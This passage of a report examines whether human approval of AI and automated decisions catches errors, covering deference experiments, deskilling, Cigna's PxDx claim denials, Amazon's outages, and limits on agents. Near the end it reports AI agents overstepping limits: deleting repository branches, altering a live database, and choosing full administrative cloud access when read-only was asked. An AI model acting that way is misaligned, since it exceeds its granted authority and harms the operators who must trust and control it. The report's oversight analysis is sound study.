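| White candidates about a quarter of the time | 25.0% | 22.7% |
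| Only non-white candidates | 9.3% | 13.8% |

(The percentages are estimates from the team's statistical model.)

When the AI was moderately biased, people's choices matched its recommendations almost exactly. Even participants who later rated the recommendations as poor had shifted their choices towards them. An employer who relied on reviewers like these to correct a discriminatory tool would get nearly the same shortlists as from the tool alone.

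The participants were not necessarily irrational. The four candidates were equally good, so someone who used the recommendation to break a tie ignored no evidence about who was best. Each participant also saw at most one set of recommendations with the extreme bias, so they had little opportunity to notice a pattern. The study is better evidence that individual approvals can't stop group discrimination than that recruiters will hire bad candidates because a machine recommended them. Participants were also recruited online and made hypothetical choices, and the largest share (39.2%) reported a small amount of experience hiring and managing people.

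Deference was much less common in two newer studies. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets gave an answer, received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could change their answer. On the easier images, they switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for members of the public of similar age and education. The rate per wrong recommendation must be higher, perhaps about double, because much of the advice was correct. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice, so the study also showed the opposite problem, algorithm aversion.

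Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain their lower rate. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, which is how justified trust should work. But they were also better at the task, with 77% accuracy in the practice round against 52% for the public, and people who know the answer have less reason to defer. The public survey was also three years older.

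In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. They changed their answer in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting an error 29 times and abandoning a correct judgement 38 times (about 7% of all assessments). Time pressure didn't make such reversals more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger.

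In both of these experiments people committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas the radiologists and recruiters saw it from the start. Anchoring could explain the different results, although the tasks and participants also differed. Effort also mattered in a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as an AI's. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work.

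There is less evidence from real workplaces. In the trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some physicians had a chatbot's help with their consultations. Their clinical notes were barely distinguishable in an analysis from those of physicians without it. This suggests that they didn't copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they caught its mistakes. The result would also be the same if they had ignored the chatbot.

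Together, the experiments support a weaker claim than the critics' strongest ones. Attentive and expert people do follow wrong advice that they could have rejected, but the rate ranges from a few percent to more than half. A company can't assume that its own reviewers are at either end of that range.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Deference would matter less if reviewers still improved the final decisions. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone (both figures are Hedges' g).

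*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that combinations of people and AI showed losses in decision-making and gains in creating content. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was better. More hopefully, the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall loss.

The evidence so far does not support that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeat the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The 95% interval for the loss, −0.52 to −0.18, is consistent with the earlier figure, so the result doesn't show that teams have become worse. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task.

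The loss estimate uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check.

A reviewer can catch many errors and still make the total worse. Suppose the hypothetical home insurer's software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 40 are wrong. A handler corrects 20 of them, but also overrides 30 of the 960 correct ones. The insurer ends up with 50 errors instead of 40. If e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false rejection rate, review reduces the number of errors only when

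ec > (1 − e)f

If the software gets 4% of cases wrong and the handler catches half of those errors, the handler must wrongly override no more than about 2% of correct recommendations to avoid adding more errors than they remove. If better software cuts the error rate to 1% and the handler still catches half the errors, the limit falls to about 0.5%.

This counts every error equally, and an insurer shouldn't. Wrongly rejecting a claim for a collapsed roof does far more harm than overpaying for a carpet. The handler in the example may be well worth having if the 20 errors she catches include wrongly rejected roof claims and her 30 mistakes are small overpayments. The meta-analyses mostly concern average performance, so they undermine the idea that adding a person improves decisions in general, but they don't settle whether a person can stop the few worst decisions.

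### Bainbridge's irony of automation

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described how automation gradually erodes operators' skills. Engineers automate the routine work and leave an operator to take over when something unusual happens. But operators learn to handle unusual events by doing the routine work, and they keep track of a plant's condition by running it. The better the automation, the less they practise and the less they know about the plant's condition when an alarm sounds. Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because operators are least prepared for the cases the company keeps them to handle.

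The argument also applies to people who approve software's recommendations. A claims handler who spent ten years assessing damp ceilings can tell when the software has misread one, but she may be less sure after five years of confirming its recommendations. A new colleague who has only ever confirmed recommendations may never learn to recognise these errors.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancerous. The usual quality measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one such growth. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without AI before and after its introduction, and found that the detection rate fell from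 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills endoscopists* gives a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall.

A drop of six points is about a fifth of the original rate, which would matter to patients. But the study was observational, with no random assignment of doctors or patients and no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. After the centres had AI, someone decided which patients would be examined without it, and those patients may have had fewer growths to find.

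The researchers adjusted for some of the differences between patients. Being 60 or older multiplied the odds of a detection by 3.6 and being male by 1.78, while exposure to AI multiplied them by 0.69. An unrecorded difference between the two groups of patients could therefore produce much of the apparent effect without being extreme. In a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, for example, the inexperienced doctors' patients were older, more often women and more likely to have symptoms in the last phase than in the first.

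Even if AI caused the whole decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have grown used to waiting for the software to highlight something, and so searched less actively when it was off. That habit might disappear after a week of unaided work, whereas lost skill would take longer to rebuild. The published comparison can't distinguish between habit and lost skill. It also measures how well doctors work without AI, which is related to, but not the same as, how well they catch its mistakes.

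Other colonoscopy studies suggest the opposite. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the findings of Okumura and colleagues a reassuring signal. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* found better results among doctors who had trained with AI, though it included only six early-career doctors at one centre. Software that points out growths trainees have missed may teach them to spot such growths themselves. Loss of skill is therefore a serious possibility, supported by one worrying result, but not yet an established effect of working with AI.

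### Whether overseeing degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger claim about AI agents, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Overseeing an agent requires critical judgement, knowledge of the work and awareness of what the agent is doing. People develop these by weighing evidence and working through problems. They do less of both when an agent does the work, so they gradually become less able to supervise it.

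Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could reinforce itself. Developers often train and evaluate systems on users' reactions. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training on those approvals could produce more such summaries, which are even harder to scrutinise. This risk is plausible, but they describe it only as a potential loop and don't document a case.

One answer is that people will adapt, as they learned to use search engines sensibly. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action within a plan already under way. This distinction is fair and shows that judging an agent's request is harder, but it doesn't show that doing so makes people worse at it.

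Their evidence for the decline also mostly concerns people who let AI do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who check its work. A handler who assesses the photographs herself and then compares her answer with the software's is still practising her trade, and may see more cases than before, whereas one who just clicks "confirm" gets no such practice. It would be more accurate to say that people lose skills they stop using, and that many approval jobs give them little reason to use those skills. Mitchell and colleagues implicitly accept this, since the remedies they propose include regular work without AI.

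### When checking costs as much as doing

Keeping reviewers fully engaged takes time, and some critics think this defeats the purpose of using AI. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that a police force can't use general-purpose AI to save analytical work and also have people fully check that work.

They contrast this with narrow tools. A tool that estimates the risk of reoffending produces a score with a known error rate, and the officer can add context that the tool lacks without repeating its calculation. A general-purpose model asked to analyse a case writes the analysis that the officer would otherwise have written. She can check it only by already knowing the right analysis or working it out herself, which makes the model's version redundant.

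Checking an AI's output can take much less time than doing the task by hand. If a task takes d hours by hand, a full check takes v hours, and a share r of the AI's outputs fail the check and must be redone by hand from scratch, then using AI with full checking takes v + rd hours on average. This saves time whenever v is less than (1 − r)d. For example, if a task takes four hours by hand and a quarter of the outputs fail, using AI saves time as long as a full check takes less than three hours.

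Code with reliable tests can easily meet this condition. Suppose a programmer needs a program to calculate holiday pay, which would take her four hours to write. The payroll department has 300 past cases in which accountants have confirmed the correct amount. An agent writes the program, and the computer checks its results against all 300 cases in a minute, which will reveal most calculation errors without her doing any calculations. She then spends 40 minutes reading the code for problems that the cases can't reveal, such as sending salaries to an outside server.

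This works because somebody else had supplied the correct answers beforehand. If the agent had written its own tests, it could have repeated the same misunderstanding in both the code and the tests. The tests must also cover what matters. Relins and Birks cite research in which code that passed automated tests was often still unfit for use.

A summary of a long case file is hard to check for omissions. Suppose an officer would need ten hours to read a 600-page file on a domestic abuse case and one hour to summarise it. A model produces a two-page summary of 30 statements, each with a page reference. She can check those references in half an hour and will find any statement the file doesn't support. But if the summary leaves out a neighbour's report, on page 412, of threats to kill, no page reference will lead her to it. To be sure that nothing important is missing, she has to read the whole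 file. Her check then takes ten and a half hours, 30 minutes less than reading the file and writing the summary herself.

She could search the file for words such as "threat" or "knife", but that only finds omissions she thinks to look for. Relins and Birks point out that a supervisor may later use an incident summary to decide whether to escalate a safeguarding concern, so the force cannot safely treat the summary as minor paperwork.

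Their argument is therefore right about tasks where the main danger is an omission that people can find only by going through all the material. It is too broad for general-purpose AI, which also does work that people can verify quickly. It also sets a standard that police forces don't apply to people. A supervisor doesn't normally re-read 600 pages to check an experienced officer's summary, because she has reason to trust the officer. A force could try to establish similar trust in a model by fully checking one summary in ten and recording what was missing. That would keep most of the savings, but it wouldn't protect people from omissions in the other nine summaries. Relins and Birks would add that findings about one use of a general-purpose model transfer poorly to another, so the force would probably have to repeat these checks for each kind of document and each new version of the model.

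### Whether explanations help

Many companies try to make checking easier by having the software explain its recommendations. *AutoAnalysis* finds that people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation, but the analysis was exploratory and compared people using AI with people working without it. An explanation can raise performance by persuading people to accept correct advice without helping them reject wrong advice.

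A randomised experiment with 101 US radiologists shows why the difference matters. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had each of them diagnose 20 cases. Some worked alone, while the rest saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

| Format of the AI's advice | Accuracy compared with no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
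|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

(The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.)

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. The last column gives little support for that, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases compared with 75% for the plain diagnosis. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained when the researchers adjusted for this difference statistically, but disappeared when they looked only at cases in which all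 three formats were right or all were wrong. The list of five diagnoses clearly did harm. It resembles the lists doctors learn to make themselves, so they may have mistaken it for careful thinking and not looked further.

Relins and Birks cite research showing that a language model's stated reasoning often doesn't reflect what determined its answer. A reviewer can therefore find the reasoning convincing without knowing why the model made its recommendation.

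An explanation seems to help mainly when it gives the reviewer something she can check. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when verifying the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. In the electrician's case, a fluent paragraph about the risks of lending to the self-employed would be even worse than "insufficient income", because it sounds like a reason. If the software listed the accounts it had counted, the loan officer could compare the list with the electrician's tax return and find the missing account in a minute. The list would help because she has a second document to compare it with, whereas the officer with the 600-page file has none.

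## Workload, incentives and blame

An officer will read a 600-page file only if her employer gives her the ten hours it takes. Critics doubt that many employers will, arguing that companies reward staff for closing cases quickly and that a quick signature is useful to a company even when it stops no errors. The first argument is easier to test, because staffing limits how long each review can last.

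### How many reviewers a full check needs

A company can work out the staffing for a review before it launches a system:

reviewers needed = cases × minutes per case ÷ minutes available per reviewer

At the hypothetical home insurer, 1,200 claims arrive each day and each handler works 420 minutes. If a proper check of the software's recommendation takes 20 minutes, the insurer needs 1,200 × 20 ÷ 420, or about 57 handlers, but it has 20. If it launches the software anyway, it has in effect decided that checks will average seven minutes.

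Instead of hiring 37 people, the insurer could have the same 20 handlers check every rejection properly, as long as it accepts that more forged invoices will get through. If 180 of the recommendations each day are rejections, checking each one for 20 minutes takes 3,600 minutes. That leaves 4,800 minutes for the other 1,020 claims, or 4.7 minutes each. In practice the handlers would have less time, because they also answer the telephone and go to meetings.

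Calculating the time available for each review can show when it is too short, but more time doesn't guarantee an effective review, because a handler with 20 minutes may still defer to the software.

### Cigna's PxDx system

The US health insurer Cigna is an unusually well-documented example of fast review. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used internal documents and interviews with former staff to describe its PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system. Cigna listed the tests and treatments it would accept for particular illnesses, and software flagged claims in which the treatment and the diagnosis didn't match.

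This is a matching algorithm, though Cigna rejects even the word "algorithm", and nothing in the description involves machine learning. The case is therefore evidence about human approval, not about AI. But a doctor who signs whatever a list produces would have no more opportunity to catch errors if a more sophisticated model replaced the list.

In many US states, a doctor must review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former Cigna employees said the company's medical directors signed rejections in batches without seeing patients' records. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took ten seconds. Documents showed more than 300,000 rejections over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

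If a full-time doctor has 280 working hours in two months, the staffing for 300,000 cases is as follows:

| Time per case | Total hours | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | 0.4 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 | 18 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 | 89 |
| 10 minutes | 50,000 | 179 |

One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she had spent all 280 working hours in that period on them, she would have had about eight seconds for each, so she can't have read the files even if the 1.2-second average is wrong.

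The figures don't show how many of the rejections were wrong. Most of the rejected claims might have deserved it, and Alan Muney, the former executive who helped build PxDx, said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny. ProPublica describes one clearly mistaken rejection, in which Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had confirmed a patient's deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no previously documented deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. One successful appeal doesn't give an error rate, but a doctor with the file open might have caught this kind of mistake.

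Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was incorrect that PxDx lets doctors reject claims without examining them. It says the system speeds up payment for routine tests by automatically approving correctly coded claims. It also says the reviews don't deny anyone care because they happen after treatment. According to Cigna, other insurers and the federal government's health programmes have used similar processes for years. Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* quotes a company statement that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx. In these replies, Cigna does not explain how a doctor could examine a claim in 1.2 seconds, and it did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

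Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they allege that its doctors used PxDx to deny claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Cigna's health plans required a medical director to decide whether a treatment was necessary, and the company argued that its doctors met this requirement because they controlled PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading in March 2025. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) reports that he found the plans did not mean an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". An Amsterdam court had taken a similar view of Uber's fraud investigators two years earlier.

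Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) describes the ruling as a decision on a motion to dismiss, although Hilton calls it a partial summary judgment. A motion to dismiss mainly tests whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true, so the ruling did not decide what Cigna's doctors had done. The judge dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. He found that three plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx, because a Cigna medical officer had stated that their claims never went through it and they offered no evidence that they had.

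The case was still in its evidence-gathering stage in August 2026. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), another plaintiff dropped out that month, leaving two plaintiffs, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The parties proposed 29 October 2026 as the date for the plaintiffs to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of other patients. The trial date is 30 November 2027. A separate class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

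### Whether weak review is useful to the company

Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared, though ProPublica does not report that pay or promotion depended on the count. There is firmer evidence of pressure to raise output in Australia's Robodebt scheme, where managers set targets for the number of debt notices.

Cigna's savings better explain why a company might keep a weak review. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test, which it had been paying for without review, to the PxDx list. A company presentation estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 rejections a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs, or roughly $135 per rejected claim. Former executives said the ordinary process, in which a nurse screens the claim and a doctor reviews it, can cost a few hundred dollars per rejection. At $200 each, reviewing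 17,800 claims this way would cost about $3.6 million, more than the $2.4 million saved by rejecting them.

A doctor's signature that takes a second costs the company almost nothing, but in states that require a doctor's review, the company may not be able to reject a claim without it. The signature has this value regardless of how often the doctor catches errors. It may even be worth more when she catches few, because the company has to pay the claim each time she corrects an error in a patient's favour.

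This doesn't prove that Cigna kept the review weak on purpose. Its executives may have thought the list so reliable that a second look would be wasteful, and Muney said that manual review would be an "administrative hassle" requiring many more doctors. A former official who helped conceive the programme said that he and others suspected it fell in a legal grey zone, but that the legal department approved it. Cigna could have had both motives, and either would lead to the same staffing.

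People in companies also resist machines when agreeing would hurt them. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* relays a Business Insider report about warehouse managers who repeatedly overrode a staffing algorithm because they feared its recommendations would leave their areas short of workers and reduce productivity. These managers were also under pressure for throughput, but it led them to override the algorithm. Pressure for throughput therefore weakens review only where approving is the quickest way to meet the target. Amazon reportedly plans tighter controls that will reduce the overrides. This may be the right decision, because nobody has published evidence on whether the managers or the algorithm made better decisions.

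### The moral crumple zone and humanwashing

A weak approver can also be useful after something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, a human operator can take the blame and protect the technology's reputation, even if the operator had little control over what happened. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" by analogy with the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

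One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. When a light on the control panel went out, operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators made serious mistakes, but the panel had misled them, and blaming the accident on operator error leaves out the role of whoever designed the panel.

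Much the same could happen at the home insurer. Suppose a customer complains about a wrongly rejected roof claim. The file shows who confirmed the rejection, so the handler's manager sends her on a training course. The insurer records the problem as solved, but she still has 60 claims to close each day.

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety operator was watching a video on her phone. US investigators blamed her inattention, but also faulted Uber for inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was careless and deserved some of the blame, but Uber had designed a job that involved watching a mostly reliable machine for hours, and people doing that predictably lose attention.

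Blame doesn't always fall only on the person who approved a decision. ProPublica named four of Cigna's medical directors, but the patients sued Cigna. Employers are often liable for their employees' mistakes, and a company has more money than a claims handler. Blaming the employee therefore probably protects a company more in internal investigations and public statements than in civil courts.

The charge of "humanwashing" is about the impression a company gives before anything fails. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares it to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates its environmental record, and argues that the phrase "human in the loop" makes a system sound safe without specifying what the human sees or can change. In early research on remotely controlled machines, the loop was a real circuit that carried information back from sensors and instructions out to motors.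 In everyday speech, keeping someone in the loop just means keeping them informed. A company can say a reviewer is "in the loop" when she is only kept informed, while its customers imagine that she controls the system.

Describing a system as having human involvement can bring legal advantages. Wilson, Swana and colleagues point to the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, which would have excluded from its scope some systems in which a human played a role. They also quote Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, who argued in 2022 that oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. Green proposes that agencies show that their oversight works before they rely on it.

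*Humanwashing* suggests testing such claims by asking what effect the human has and what evidence supports it. If the human has no evident effect, the paper considers the claim probable humanwashing. Customers and regulators can sensibly ask this question, but it is a poor way to establish deceit, because many companies have never measured their reviewers' effect and may sincerely believe that the reviewers help. The paper also does not count how often companies mislead people in this way, and it proposes surveys and workplace observation to find out what reviewers do.

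### Amazon's response to its outages

Companies often respond to a failure by adding another approval. Amazon reportedly did so in early 2026, although it disputes much of the story.

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an interruption to a tool that customers use to track their costs. The Financial Times linked the interruption to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. It also introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Blaming the user resembles Elish's crumple zone, though Amazon also changed the system.

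Amazon's retail website had several serious failures within a week in March 2026. According to NDTV's *Amazon Announces 90-Day Code Safety Reset Amid AI-Related Outages. Know Details*, which relays a Business Insider report on internal documents, a failure on 2 March led to about 120,000 lost orders, and Amazon's AI assistant Q was one of the causes. An outage on 5 March led to 6.3 million lost orders. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, recounts a Financial Times report that a briefing note for a meeting had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting.

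According to PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code*, the briefing note said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Business Insider described a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems, in which two people had to review each change and engineers had to document it in an approval tool. An executive called this "controlled friction". The reset also included automated checks against the company's reliability rules.

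Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company also denies reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Business Insider report, since a temporary rule for every change to critical systems is not a rule about AI tools. But Amazon specifically denies that junior engineers need senior sign-off (Fortune, 2026), so that requirement remains in dispute.

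There is also no public evidence on whether the reset worked. Amazon has not published how many outages occurred before and after it, or how many faulty changes the additional reviewers caught. Amazon revised its guideline for software engineers in October 2026. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) presents the result of the work as more important than the choice of tools. That may reduce any pressure to use AI for its own sake, but it isn't evidence about sign-off.

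Whether another reviewer could have helped depends on the reported cause of each incident. A senior engineer who knew that the wiki was out of date could have caught the bad advice, but one who relied on the same wiki would probably have agreed with it. According to the internal documents, the 5 March outage resulted from a change that someone released without going through the formal approval process. Requiring a second approval doesn't help if engineers can skip the process, so software that blocks unapproved changes would be more useful there.

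Additional sign-off also takes reviewers' time. Suppose a senior engineer supports eight junior colleagues, each of whom makes five AI-assisted changes a day. At 15 minutes per review, she would need 10 hours a day, but she works seven. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and announced another 16,000 cuts in January. The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages* reports that engineers were dealing with more urgent incidents, though Amazon denies that the job cuts contributed to the disruption. If AI tools increase the number of changes while the number of senior engineers falls, each review has to get shorter unless the company slows its releases.

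### What a named approver adds

Defenders of approval can accept much of this and still want a person's name on the decision. A named approver can answer for it afterwards. She may take more care because her name is on it, and so may the colleagues who submit work to her. People harmed by the decision can take their objections to her. For rare and expensive decisions, even an imperfect check may cost far less than the mistake it could prevent.

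Hospitals and banks have long relied on two-person checks, so these are a good test of whether a second signature makes work safer. Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk medicines. A review by Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found insufficient evidence that double checking leads to fewer errors than single checking. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving about 5,000 doses to children in hospital. Where the rules required a double check, it made no clear difference to the error rate. The second nurse hardly ever checked independently, and usually knew what the first had concluded. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked without being required to, but those nurses may have been more careful in general.

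In banks, one person, the "maker", enters a payment and another, the "checker", approves it. In August 2020 Citibank had three people handle a payment to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to send about $8 million in interest and sent almost $900 million. According to the US court that heard the dispute, all three believed that one setting would keep the rest of the money inside the bank, when the software required three settings. The case shows that three approvals give little protection when everyone shares the same misunderstanding, though it doesn't show how many mistaken payments such checks stop each year.

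Two reviewers who each catch 20% of errors will together catch 36% (1 − 0.8²) if their misses are unrelated, but only 20% if they always miss the same errors, even though the company pays for both. Experience in hospitals and banks gives little reason to assume that the misses are unrelated.

Approval that catches few errors can still have other benefits, but it provides accountability only if the approver had a fair chance of catching the error. A doctor who had eight seconds to review each claim can't reasonably answer for the medical judgement, although she can answer for signing a statement that she had made one. The executive who decided how many doctors to employ is the better person to hold responsible. A company could preserve accountability by recording who set the workload as well as who signed.

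Deterrence is likely to fade once colleagues notice that the reviewer approves everything. Review may even make engineers less careful, if they rely on somebody else to check their changes. A junior engineer may take more care when a senior colleague will read her work, but an AI agent won't unless its developers have built or trained it to respond that way.

The right to object is weakened least, because it depends on a new review rather than the original one. In the vitamin D case, the outside reviewer corrected the error both Cigna doctors had made. But Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx rejection. If 10% of 300,000 rejections were wrong and those patients appealed at that rate, 1,500 of the 30,000 wrong decisions would be reviewed again. An appeal also doesn't require a human signature on the original decision, since a company can let people challenge a decision it openly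 describes as automated.

A check that catches few errors can still be worth its cost when decisions are rare and the possible loss is large. If we ignore false rejections, the average saving per check is the share of items that are bad, times the share of bad items caught, times the loss from a bad item that gets through. Suppose 4% of claim recommendations are wrong, the average loss is £500 and handlers catch 10% of the errors. Each check saves £2 on average but takes seven minutes of a handler's time, which costs £3.50 at £30 an hour. Now suppose one in 50 proposed systems would cause a loss of £5 million, and the review committee also catches only 10% of them. Each review saves £10,000 on average and might cost £2,000 in staff time. The committee is well worth its cost, but it still approves nine out of ten harmful systems, so its approval is weak evidence that a system is safe.

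## Limits on what systems may do and automated review

A company that can't rely on its approvers to catch every error can try to make the errors less harmful. It can limit in advance what a system can do, so that some mistakes are impossible and others do little damage. It can also have software check the actions that could still cause harm, and call in a person only when the software repeatedly flags problems.

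### Five limits on an agent with a customer database

An AI agent can do serious damage while trying to help. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, its agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a remote code repository. In another, it tried to change the structure of a live database. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested coding agents on harmless but incomplete instructions and found that they overstepped consistently, whichever model they used.

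Suppose the hypothetical home insurer gives an agent access to its database of 200,000 customers, so that it can correct contact details and pay small refunds. A clerk tells the agent to tidy up duplicate records, and the agent treats everyone with the same surname and address as one person. With full access, it could delete thousands of genuine customers in a few seconds. The insurer could reduce this danger with five kinds of limit:

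| Limit | Rule for the insurer's agent | Cost in convenience |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | It can read names, addresses and policy numbers and change contact details, but can't read medical notes or delete records | Staff handle every request that needs more access |
| Isolated environment | It tries out new procedures on a copy of the database with invented customers | Someone has to maintain the copy, which lacks the oddities of real records |
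| Spending and volume caps | It can change 500 records and refund £1,000 a day | After a storm, hundreds of legitimate changes wait until the next day |
| Reversible actions | The database keeps the old version of each record for 30 days, and emails wait 15 minutes before they leave | Customers wait longer for replies, and the insurer stores more personal data |
| Actions never allowed | It can't export the customer list or touch the backups | An employee does these jobs by hand when they are legitimate |

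Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access it needs for its task. This is hard to do with AI agents because nobody knows in advance what a request will require. Wu, Yang and colleagues note in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that developers often give agents unrestricted access, since an agent can only use the tools and data it knows about. Agents may also choose too much access themselves. Anthropic describes a case in which an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, but auto mode blocked the action.

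Users aren't very good at setting these limits either. The 205 participants in a study by Wu, Yang and colleagues often granted too much access or too little. The team trained a model that predicted each person's choices correctly 85.1% of the time, or 94.4% when it was confident. This could spare users many permission prompts. But the model learns from what people say they would allow in imagined scenarios, so someone who habitually shares too much may get an assistant that does the same.

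Restrictions also make agents less useful. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 coding agents 89 tasks, first with unrestricted access to the machine and then under restrictions that companies commonly use. The strictest setting allowed connections only to approved internet addresses, made most files read-only and removed administrator rights. Every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its average cost per task rose, by 16.0% to 167.3%.

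Seven of the tasks were impossible under the strictest setting because they required something it prohibited. They could account for at most 7.9 points (7/89) of an agent's loss, so the agents that lost about 18 points must also have failed at tasks they could still have done. Most of these additional failures were runs that hit the time limit or ended with a wrong solution, and relatively few agents gave up early. When an agent finishes with a wrong solution instead of giving up, a human reviewer has to notice the error. The agents didn't know about the restrictions beforehand, so a company that describes its rules to an agent might see a smaller loss. The experiment also didn't measure how much harm the restrictions prevented.

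How many points an agent loses depends on which restrictions apply. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, running in the company's coding tool Codex, losing administrator rights alone accounted for 15.3 of the 18.0 points. The insurer should therefore test each of its limits separately before deciding that the agent is useless under all of them.

Caps work differently from the other limits, because they don't depend on knowing which actions are dangerous. If nobody notices that the agent is paying refunds to the wrong people, the loss is at most

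daily cap × days until someone notices

With a daily cap of £1,000 and a check every five working days, the insurer can lose up to £5,000 between checks. It can set the cap based on how much it can afford to lose, which is easier than predicting every mistake the agent might make. Halving the time between checks would halve the possible loss without delaying any customers.

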